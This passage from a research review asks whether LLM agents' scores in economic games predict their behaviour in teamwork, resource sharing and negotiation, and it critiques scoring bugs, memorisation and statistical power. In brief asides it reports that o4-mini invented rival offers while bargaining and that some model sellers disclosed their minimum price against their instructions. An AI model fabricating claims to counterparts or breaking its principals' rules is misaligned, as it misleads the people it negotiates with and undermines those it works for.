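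At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when the persona prompt said "You are selfish" than when it said "You are cooperative". Claude and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more as selfish agents at every scale. One guess is that a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation helps the police, which would mean betraying the partner. That could explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the payoffs grew.

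Han and colleagues list several possible causes of the scale effect, including the way models process fractions and habits copied from human text about high stakes, but their experiment can't separate them. Real tasks don't come with a payoff scale, so someone who wants to forecast how Grok will share a computing budget has no basis for choosing between the score from payoffs of 0.02 and the score from payoffs of 2,000.

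### Remembering a game or working it out

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf tested whether models were reproducing familiar answers to the classic games, as Feng and colleagues had warned they might, or working from the payoffs in front of them. He ran four versions of each game:

1. the standard version
2. a version with a new cover story and new option names but the same payoffs
3. a version with new wording and shifted numbers
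4. a version with payoffs altered so that the famous answer no longer pays

In a separate session, he also asked each model whether it could name the game from the instructions.

In the fourth version of the ultimatum game, where players split 100 points, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. People playing the standard game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. A model that calculates its payoff should now reject anything below 40, while one that copies how people usually play should still accept 33 or 37. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two. In the first design, most models never received such an offer, because the proposer was a copy of the same model and didn't happen to make one. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, many times each.

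| Behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Rejected offers up to 37 and accepted 40 or more, as the payoffs require | R1-Distill |
| Moved its cutoff in the right direction, but not to the right place | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Moved its cutoff in the wrong direction | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B |
| Had no cutoff in the standard game, then adopted the human one in the altered game | Qwen3-32B |
| Had no clear cutoff in the altered game | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |
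| Rejected almost every offer even in the standard game | Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 points when rejecting them would have brought 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including one of 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. A simple rejection rate would be misleading here, because a model that rejects everything gets most of the altered game right and would seem to follow the payoffs while ignoring them.

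The altered Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation the better choice in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting at the end is the textbook strategy in the standard game when its length is known, but here it lost points. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this pattern. A tester who relies on last-round defection should check that it disappears when defecting no longer earns more points.

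A model's ability to name the game did not predict any of these behaviours, so asking a model if it knows a game is a poor test of whether it is playing from memory.

R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve models with reasoning training, which suggests that such training helps models respond to the payoffs they actually face. But this is only one model, and all twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger reasoning models may well pass the ultimatum test. The evidence shows that recall can be mistaken for a preference, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the models that companies deploy.

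A result can also be wrongly attributed to memorization. Bin Tareaf ran a naming game in which 24 agents try to settle on the same name from a list of ten. In five models whose records he could check, the first twenty pairs all agreed on the first name in the list. He first concluded that the models were reproducing a known experiment and not negotiating. But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and his program had filled in the first name whenever it couldn't read an answer. When he gave each agent its own order and filled gaps at random, the agents still settled on a common name, which showed that they were negotiating and that the shared order had hidden it. Those five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, whereas the original runs had reached agreement by the 50th, the earliest point his rule could detect.

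### When the recorded moves are wrong

Pechon-Elkins and Chun rechecked the raw answers behind the first release of their study and had to withdraw several of its main results, in large part because their program had filled in default moves when the length limit left an answer empty.

When a model failed to answer in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its move was recorded as a defection by default. These defaults made up 78% of the moves recorded for Kimi K2, a reasoning model that the first release had credited with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the default happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer appeared to play perfectly. The errors also affected the ratings of models that had answered every time, because those ratings depended on games against models that hadn't. In the bluffing game, wins against such opponents had raised the other models' ratings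 by 43 to 176 points, on a scale like the one used in chess.

A second problem with the bluffing game was that its target bluffing rate came from payoffs the program had never used. Each player gets a secret value from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns points, but the other player can challenge it. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. The first release reported that the models approached the equilibrium rate derived from the unused payoffs, which was to bluff 34% of the time with a value of 3 or less.

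Solving the actual game gives a different equilibrium. A player with a 1 always bluffs, claiming 5 or 6 with equal probability. A player with a 2 always bluffs, claiming 3 or 4 with equal probability. Everyone else is honest. Two of the three low values therefore lead to a bluff, so the target is 2/3. A claim of 6 shows why this is stable. It comes from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and from an honest 6 with probability 1/6, so the chance that it is a bluff is

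(1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3.

A challenger then expects 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points and has no reason to prefer challenging or staying quiet.

The models' bluffing rate had seemed to approach the theoretical value of 0.340 because the data included default moves, which are never bluffs in this game. These defaults pulled the recorded rate down to about 0.34 in the last rounds. Among genuine answers, the rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.64 throughout. Two unrelated mistakes had together produced a near-perfect match with theory, so nobody had a reason to look for errors.

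The third correction reversed a finding about wording. The researchers had described the bluffing game in three ways, and the first release reported that two models stopped bluffing entirely under the two new descriptions. They only appeared to stop because the logs for those versions lacked a field the analysis needed, and the analysis recorded the missing data as zero. The corrected bluffing rates for values of 3 or less are below.

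| Model | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The new wording made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often but didn't change how often Claude Haiku bluffed. Each figure comes from only ten games, but the difference for GPT-4o-mini is much too large to be noise. The descriptions differ in more than style, though, because only the original uses the word "bluff", and the other two show the permitted range of claims more prominently.

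The audit also removed the first release's headline result, a correlation of −0.95 between how well models bluff and how well they judge what a partner knows. Only four models had valid data on both skills, and their correlation was −0.36. With four models, even a perfect correlation could not have been significant at the 5% level in the researchers' test.

### Checks a usable score should pass

A tester should first read the raw answers and publish the share of each model's moves that the program filled in with a default. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice when they couldn't read an answer, and allowed defaults for no more than 2% of moves in any run. The choice of default still matters, because if it is defection, a model that is slow to answer will look selfish. Running scripted players through the whole process also helps. A scripted player that always bluffs would have scored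 zero in the reworded versions of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's game, which would have made the error obvious.

The score should stay roughly constant under changes that carry no information, such as reordering or renaming the options, changing the layout of the prompt or changing the units of the payoffs. There is no natural cutoff, but shifts in the score should be small compared with the differences between models. Suppose that half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models and half from how each model reacts to a particular wording. A test with one wording then has a reliability of 0.5. If the reactions to different wordings are independent, averaging over ten wordings raises the reliability to 10 × 0.5/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 0.91. The tester should also report the range, because an average can hide the fact that a model always cooperates with one layout and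 never with another.

A score should also move when the payoffs change in a way that matters, because stability alone isn't enough, as GPT-3.5 shows. A model that cooperates because cooperation brings a higher payoff should stop when it no longer does, and one that rejects low offers to avoid a loss should accept them when rejecting them would mean a larger loss. If the payoffs don't affect a model's choices, the game isn't measuring how the model handles a conflict of interest.

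At least one version of the test should describe the outcomes only in words, because the purpose is to forecast behaviour where nobody states the payoffs. If the models rank differently in that version than in the numerical one, the numerical ranking is a poor basis for a forecast. A claim about AI agents in general also requires testing several model families. Testing only DeepSeek V3.2 would have suggested that layout doesn't matter, while testing only GPT-5.2 would have suggested that it matters more than almost anything else.

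These checks multiply the number of games needed, but the games are cheap. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 to collect their 1,855 games, so ten versions of each would have cost about $800.

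## Direct tests of whether game scores predict other behaviour

A score that passes all of these checks may still not predict behaviour outside the games. To test this, researchers have to measure the same models in games and in other settings, and few have done so. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies typically estimate a model's preferences within one task, or elicit preferences without testing whether they explain behaviour in strategically different settings.

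The largest direct test is by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports. They conclude that how the models play the games predicts how good the reports are.

### Six games and a research project

By default, each game had two groups of five players, all running on the same model, and the researchers ran it 50 times. In each game, each player mainly chose a number from 0 to 10.

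| Game | What the number means | Selfish benchmark | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort, where rewards depend on the lowest effort among all ten players | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens taken from a stock, where whatever is left triples and is shared | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay to fine members of their own group | 10 | 0 |
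| Collective Risk | Contribution per round towards a target, with a 50% chance of losing all savings if the players miss it | 0 | Just enough to reach the target |
| O-Ring | Units taken from a shared pool to improve one's own work | 0 | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens put into the group's pot | 0 | 10 |

A model's averages in the six games make up its "cooperative profile". Larger models played closer to the outcome that is best for everyone. Reasoning models did not differ credibly from the others.

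For the reports, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. The first prepared a dataset, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote the paper. The datasets covered animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. Kumar and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they knew the correct findings. The four teams shared one token budget of between $0.50 and $10.

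GPT-5.4-mini graded each report on accuracy (whether the findings were right), quality (how rigorous the analysis was) and completeness (how many of seven sections had real content). The researchers varied the task, the budget, how much of the budget agents could see, the team size and the prompt. Testing every model in every condition would have taken 49,200 runs, so they sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition and did 17,388 runs.

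### From game scores to report scores

The statistical model has two levels. The first allows for noise in the game scores. It treats model *i*'s observed average in game *g* as its true tendency θ plus sampling error:

observed averageᵢg = θᵢg + error, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of that average

The less precise an average is, the more the estimate of θ moves towards the mean of all models. The second level predicts the report score of model *i* in condition *k*:

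report scoreᵢₖ = α + β·θᵢ + γ·xₖ + δ·bᵢ + error

Here θᵢ contains the model's six game tendencies, xₖ describes the condition, and bᵢ contains five controls for ability: the model's size, whether it is a reasoning version, and its scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The six coefficients in β are the ones of interest. Each gives the change in a report score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the corresponding game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the equation stays the same.

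| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Extraction with sanctions | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Collective Risk contribution | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for every coefficient except 0.043, the one for common-pool extraction and completeness.

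O-Ring withdrawal is the only one of the six scores whose coefficient has the same sign for all three outcomes. Without O-Ring, where the best choice is in the middle of the range, 15 coefficients remain. More cooperative play goes with better reports in 6 of them and worse reports in 9, including all five coefficients for report completeness. These are not simple correlations, because each coefficient holds the other games constant. Still, a company that chose models for being cooperative in these games would have little reason to expect better reports.

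Some of the coefficients are fragile, including those for the two common-pool scores. The extraction phase is the same in both games, so models probably score similarly on both. When two predictors are nearly identical, a regression can give them large coefficients of opposite sign that depend on the few models for which they differ. Kumar and colleagues also fitted the two levels separately to check that the report scores had not influenced the estimates of θ, and the two coefficients for quality shrank from 0.651 and −0.520 to 0.418 and −0.261. They interpret the contrast between the two games as sensitivity to punishment. They expected better collaboration from models that extract less when others can fine them, but the coefficients for accuracy and completeness indicate the opposite.

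### What the O-Ring score measures

The O-Ring result is the most consistent, and it held up when the researchers fitted the levels separately. The abstract contrasts investing in team production with "greedy strategies", but a player who takes units in this game isn't being greedy. Each unit costs the player one point and improves the player's work. A team's output is

1,000 × (share of the 200-unit pool left) × (product of the five members' quality),

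where a member's quality is the number of units taken divided by 10. Both teams need an output of at least 50, and then all ten players get 20 points each. If everyone takes 6, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54, which is enough, and each player ends with 14 points. If everyone takes 5, each team produces only about 23.

If one player drops from 6 to 5, their team falls to about 46 and everyone loses the reward, so nobody gains by taking less when the others take 6. As in a Stag Hunt, the only risk is that the others won't do their part, and players have no incentive to exploit each other.

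The equation fits a single straight line to the whole range of amounts taken, so, other things equal, it predicts the best reports from a model that takes nothing and guarantees failure in the game. It would make sense for a model that takes more than 6 to run a project badly, because it wastes resources, but a model that takes less than 6 lets its team down.

The O-Ring result could also arise because some models misunderstand the rules. Kumar and colleagues observe that small models such as Qwen3-4B tended to choose extreme numbers whatever the game. Some contributed about 9 tokens a round in Collective Risk, where 1 to 2 would have been enough. A model that can't tell when a high number helps may also struggle to analyse a dataset. The five ability controls reduce this problem but don't rule it out. Kumar and colleagues warn that an underlying capability could drive both results, and they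 describe their findings as predictive associations rather than causal effects.

The printed instructions may have added to the confusion. Groups had five members by default, but the standard public goods prompt describes the group's pot as split among eight. The sanctions prompt also mentions eight players, although there were ten.

### Why the intervals are probably too narrow

A model's game scores are the same in every condition, so they can explain only differences between the 41 models. Neither the equation nor the full table of results in the appendix includes an error term for each model, although the researchers' regression for the games does. If a model writes unusually good reports for a reason that the equation leaves out, that reason will raise its scores in all of its conditions, about 85 on average, but the equation treats each condition as a separate piece of evidence.

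The usual correction multiplies the width of an interval by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of observations per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that a model's observations have in common. With *m* = 85 and ρ = 0.2, the intervals should be about 4.2 times as wide. The value of ρ here is only a guess. If it is right, the O-Ring interval for accuracy would reach zero, and the one for Weakest-Link and accuracy would extend well past it. The O-Ring intervals for quality and completeness would still exclude zero. The true correction could be larger, because coverage was uneven, from 6 conditions for Gemma 4 31B to 179 for a version of Granite 4.

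The equation also includes eleven measures that vary only between models. That is a lot for 41 models from 12 families, some of which are reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model. The researchers fitted the equation to all 41 models, without holding any out to test its predictions.

### Teams that share a goal

The agents writing a report share a single goal, so the task tests teamwork more than how they handle conflicts of interest. The shared budget was supposed to add some conflict, because a team that overspends leaves less for the next team.

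But money was rarely scarce. At the study's token prices, the average run cost about 16 cents, a third of the smallest budget, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents. Increasing the budget from $0.50 to $10 had no detectable effect on any of the three scores. A common-pool game tests restraint when a resource is scarce, so the study can't show whether models that take too much in a game also take too much from colleagues who need it.

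Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment, prompting the agents in some conditions to consider what the others were thinking. In the games, the prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the best outcome for everyone, on a scale where 1 is the distance between that outcome and the selfish one. In the reports, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no credible effect on accuracy or quality. It also didn't significantly change how often teams used each other's work. If cooperativeness in the games were what makes a good research team, the prompt should have improved the reports more generally, though its effect in the games may have been too small for this to show.

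The researchers also counted 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms in the teams' discussions, such as terms for giving or claiming credit. After correcting for the number of themes, they found no theme that was significantly related to how cooperatively the model had played the games. Word counts are crude, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the games detect a general social style.

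### Games as a cheap first screen

Kumar and colleagues mainly want to use the games as a fast screen before expensive deployments. One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the research project. A stable profile took about 20 passes, which is about as long as three project runs.

A company that cares about one workflow could use the half hour the games take to run the workflow itself three times. Three runs would give a noisy estimate, but they would directly measure performance on the task the company cares about. The games would save time if one set of scores predicted performance in many workflows, but the study covers only one kind. Its O-Ring score might still help a company rule out the weakest models, even if nobody knows why the score works, but the company would need to check it on models that Kumar and colleagues didn't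 use.

### Forecasting one game from another

Two other studies report more accurate forecasts, but of behaviour much closer to the games the forecasts were based on. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game scenarios. Its method observes a model in 5 to 10 scenarios and forecasts the model's behaviour in other scenarios. On average, the forecasts accounted for 51% of the variation (R² = 0.51), and the highest figure was 70%.

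An R² of 0.51 means that the typical error is 70% (√0.49) of what it would be if the forecaster always guessed the average. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across scenarios, the typical error drops from 30 points to 21. That is useful, and it suggests that a model's choices in different games aren't random. But the held-out scenarios were similar games, so the result doesn't show whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour in an unstructured task.

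Za and colleagues also found that a model cooperates as much with a stranger whose choices correlate with its own as with a copy of itself. This fits Kundu and colleagues' finding that many models cooperate when told their partner reasons as they do. A model that cooperates in self-play may therefore cooperate with another company's agent only if it believes the two of them reason alike. An instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families, so a forecast for one family may be wrong for another even with the same prompt.

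Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, forecast the moves of 91 agents that students had built for a competition. The agents bargained over a sum of money or the price of a good and could send messages. The forecasting program had learned from games between 13 frontier models, and the researchers also gave it up to 16 earlier games played by the agent it was forecasting.

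For decisions to accept or reject an offer, the score was how often the program gave a higher probability of acceptance to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. In the bargaining game, the best version scored 0.67 when given none of the agent's earlier games and 0.83 when given 16.

In the price negotiations, the agent's identity mattered much less to the forecasts than the situation. One version of the program scored 0.83 with all its information, 0.82 without the marker showing which games came from the same agent, and only 0.62 without the state of the game, such as the offers so far. A forecast can therefore look accurate mainly because most agents respond similarly to a good offer. In an open-ended setting, the program may not have such a clear description of the situation and would have to rely more on information about the agent. Shapira and colleagues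 also tested their program only on games of the same two kinds, and they note that these are controlled abstractions, not real markets.

### Changing a model in one game and testing it elsewhere

A correlation between game scores and other behaviour may have a hidden common cause. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, avoided this problem by training a disposition into a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. One version, which they called the rational agent, learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other, the moral agent, learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it did.

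The training affected behaviour in tasks very unlike the game. In one set of questions, the agents had to imagine riding in a driverless car that could save 20 pedestrians only by killing its passengers. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that always saves the most lives. The moral agent averaged about 66 whether the other passenger was a relative or a coworker, while the rational agent averaged 20 with a relative and 88 with a coworker. In an earlier set of questions, though, both agents and the original GPT-4o agreed that the car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians.

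This is good evidence that what a model learns in a game can affect its behaviour elsewhere. But the direction of the effects would have been hard to forecast:

- Someone who knew that the rational agent had learned to be selfish would expect it to want a car that protects its passengers. With a relative aboard, its willingness to buy one averaged 0, compared with 14 for the original GPT-4o.
- The moral agent usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two competing firms face a similar dilemma, in which cooperating with each other means keeping prices high. In simulated price competition, however, the moral agents set the lowest prices when the prompt encouraged high ones, and the original GPT-4o set the highest. There were only three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and prompt.
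- The rational agent, moving second, never returned cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust game that posed the same choice between a fair split and a larger payoff for itself, it returned the money 55% of the time.

The training examples also contained written reasoning about expected payoffs, so the agents may have learned a way of solving problems as well as a set of preferences. That would make it harder to attribute the effects in other tasks to a social disposition.

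### How many models a test needs

A direct test also needs enough models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation *r* across *n* models must exceed

*r* = *t*/√(*n* − 2 + *t*²),

where *t* is the critical value of Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom.

| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 41 | 0.31 |
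| 100 | 0.20 |

A study with ten models can therefore easily miss a useful relationship. If it finds a significant one, its estimate will probably be too high, because only large correlations reach significance in a sample that small. With 41 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 would still have a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.70, so the game score might account for anywhere from about 5% to nearly half of the variation in the other behaviour.

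For an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation, a study needs about 29 models if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3, which is more than the thresholds suggest. It needs more still if some of the models are near-copies of each other. Testing six games against three outcomes also gives a researcher 18 chances to find a significant correlation by luck.

### A study that could settle the matter

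The best test would give each agent a different employer and its own stake in the outcome. For example, agents for two companies might share a server for a week, and each company's jobs would finish sooner if its agent took more than its share. Researchers would need several such tasks with different structures, some like a Prisoner's Dilemma and others like a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

Researchers could check the structure of each task with a Schelling diagram, as Guo and colleagues did for their river and orchard worlds. Those worlds also draw their hidden rules from tens of millions of combinations, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same version before. The researchers could then compare how well game scores predict behaviour in tasks that share the game's structure and in tasks that don't. If the scores predict behaviour only in the matching tasks, a tester would have to know the structure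 of a new setting before using them there. If they predict behaviour in both about equally well, that would be evidence of a general disposition.

The game scores should be averaged over many wordings, payoff scales and languages, since Han and colleagues found that payoff scale and language both affect cooperation. In the open-ended tasks, graders who haven't seen the game scores should rate how an agent treated the others separately from how well it did its job. Otherwise, an agent might get credit for restraint when it left the server free only because its own jobs kept crashing. Two sets of graders should rate some of the same logs, to show how much of the weakness in any correlation comes from noise in the ratings.

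Before anyone runs the tasks, the researchers should publish a numerical forecast for every model from its game scores, along with three rival forecasts that use no games: one that gives every model the same average, one based on size and ability benchmarks, and one based on a short trial of the task itself. The games are worth using only if their forecasts are more accurate than the first two. Comparing them with the third shows whether the games save any effort. The fairest comparison would use models from developers whose models weren't used to fit the forecasts, and the analysis would include an error term for each model and each developer.

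With about 85 models, such a study could detect a correlation of 0.3. Finding that many models different enough to count separately would be harder than paying for the runs, at least for small models. All of Kumar and colleagues' project runs come to roughly $2,700 at their own token prices. The researchers would also have to repeat the forecasts on new releases, because cooperation can change sharply between generations of one developer's models, as Affonso found.

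## Bargaining from the ultimatum game to a real market

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed journal articles and found that papers using the ultimatum game often link it to negotiations. Researchers have watched AI models bargain in settings that range from a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a week-long market in real belongings. The richer settings reveal behaviour that can't occur in an ultimatum game, but they also make the causes of that behaviour harder to identify.

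### What theory predicts

A purely selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that both players' strategies are optimal at every point in the game, including points that are never reached. The game has other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder plans to reject any offer below 40 points out of 100, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40. But the plan is an empty threat, because a responder offered 20 points would lose them by rejecting the offer.

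Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers lets the responder reply with a counter-offer. The players take turns proposing for as long as they like, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by a discount factor *d*, which is below 1. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can get. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The current proposer therefore has to offer *dx* and keeps the rest:

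*x* = 1 − *dx*, so *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.53. *Information Bargaining* (2025) adds that the players agree in the first round and that the proposer's advantage disappears as *d* approaches 1. If *d* is 0, the money is worthless after one refusal, so the proposer takes everything, as in the ultimatum game.

When the players differ in patience, the first proposer's share is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂), where *d*₁ is the proposer's discount factor and *d*₂ the responder's. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 71% when the responder's is 0.8. If they swap discount factors, the proposer gets 36%.

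Both theories predict that agents will reach a deal immediately and that their messages won't affect its terms, since a friendly message changes neither the sum being split nor how much the agents lose by waiting. The theories differ on what those terms will be. An agent that can make one final offer should get nearly everything, while two equally patient agents that can both make offers should split the gains almost evenly. It isn't obvious what patience means for a language model, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that the discount factor has a different economic meaning when models bargain with each other. An agent doesn't need the money by a certain date, although its owner might.

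Human bargaining partly fits the second theory. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less. But buyers and sellers made concessions over several rounds instead of agreeing at once. Immediate agreement requires each side to know how patient the other side is and how much the other side values the deal, and people selling things online rarely know either.

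### Offers and refusals in the abstract games

Most of the bargaining studies Teo reviewed found that models propose more equal splits than people do and reject fewer unfair offers. In one, by Kitadai and colleagues, models with stronger reasoning played closer to the equilibrium than to the human results. But individual models vary widely, as Bin Tareaf's small models did.

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tested alternating offers with 13 models, and also had people play against models. In each game, two players divided a sum of money that could lose up to 20% of its value with each round of delay. In some versions, they could attach messages to their offers. Messages made outcomes fairer and less wasteful, but by less than two percentage points on either measure.

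People earned more than any model when they made the first offer and less than any model when they moved second. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model. The 0.63 correlation would also be high if people simply accepted more first offers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) explains that the people didn't know they were playing a model, because the interface gave the opponent a name such as Alice.

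A one-shot ultimatum game can't reveal anchoring because it has only one offer, but it lets a tester put the same offers to every model, as Bin Tareaf did. With alternating offers, what a model faces in the third round depends on what both players did in the first two, so its payoff depends partly on its opponent. For example, Mistral Large ranked 11th of the 13 models as first proposer, yet it earned more than any other model in that role against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

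### Haggling over a price

In both games, the players know how much money there is to divide. A buyer and a seller usually don't, because each knows only their own limit. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave four small OpenAI models a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier experiment. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, either in free text or by exchanging only numbers. The table shows the median prices.

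| Negotiators | Free text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People split the gain evenly, as two equally patient bargainers should. In two of the models, the typical seller gave the entire gain to the buyer. Teo's review reports that models tend to propose equal splits, so a reader of it would have expected prices near $230,000.

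Letting negotiators use words hardly changed the prices, but it showed how the models argued. o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal, such as a rival offer, in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people. The difference is only a few conversations, so it may be due to chance. Still, players in an ultimatum game can't make such a claim, because they have no private facts to lie about. Some sellers also told the buyer their lowest price, although their instructions forbade it.

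A realistic story includes details whose effects nobody can predict. In further versions, Shah and colleagues gave one side more bargaining power, through a better alternative or less time pressure, and sometimes left out the description of the house and its neighbourhood. When the buyer had the stronger position and the description was included, copies of o4-mini still settled at the buyer's maximum of $235,000. Without the description, they settled at $225,000, the bottom of the possible range.

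Free text can even make it hard to tell whether there was a deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two models bargained 30 times in each format. Every negotiation ended in a deal when the agents had to use a fixed format for offers, and about 97% and 93% did in open dialogue. A first analysis had shown a much larger gap, mainly because the program misclassified how some conversations ended.

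### Stronger models and the opening price

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, December 2025) tested six larger models in NegotiationArena, an existing set of bargaining games in ordinary language. In one game, a seller with a cost of 40 met a buyer willing to pay 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, a difference that a single generosity score couldn't represent.

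Ríos and colleagues also looked for anchoring. Claude and Gemini each played 100 games against copies of themselves, with the seller's cost drawn from between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit from between 60 and 80. The researchers converted each price to a scale from 0 at the seller's cost to 1 at the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between opening and final prices on this scale was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They conclude that better reasoning doesn't remove anchoring. Models had seemed not very susceptible to it based on the 0.18 in GLEE.

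The higher correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the sellers' opening prices clustered at round numbers, especially 50, whatever their costs. Suppose every seller opened at 55 and every pair settled at 50. The positions of the opening and final prices would be 0.875 and 0.75 with limits of 20 and 60, and 0.375 and 0.25 with limits of 40 and 80. These positions would be strongly correlated even though the opening price never varied and so could not have influenced the final price. To measure anchoring properly, an experimenter would have to set the opening prices at random, but the models in these games chose their own.

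### Six parties and five issues

The scoreable games of Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) come from exercises that teach people to negotiate. Six parties discuss five issues in a building project. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the first party names a final package, which succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimums, including the two with a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible packages would succeed. An agent therefore has to work out what several others want and find a package that suits them, whereas an ultimatum proposer has to satisfy only one player, whose payoff is known.

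Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models, running each game 20 times. They also wrote a simple program that uses no language model. In it, each party changes the previous proposal in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. The table shows how often the final package succeeded.

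| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

With 20 runs, differences of about 20 points could be chance, but Mistral Small's fall from 80% to 0% is too large to be chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective ranking of models by negotiating skill. If a model's success varies this much between games with the same format and similar scoring, there is little reason to expect an ultimatum score to predict that success.

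Group success was also a poor indicator of how individual agents behave. When the replication researchers told one party to sabotage the deal, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 90%, whereas the same instruction had lowered GPT-4's rate from 81% to 63% in the original study. The researchers also found that most apparent leaks of private scores occurred because the program showed a model's private notes to everyone whenever the model left out a formatting tag.

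### What succeeded in a large competition

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then carried out 180,098 negotiations. In the main round, every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions.

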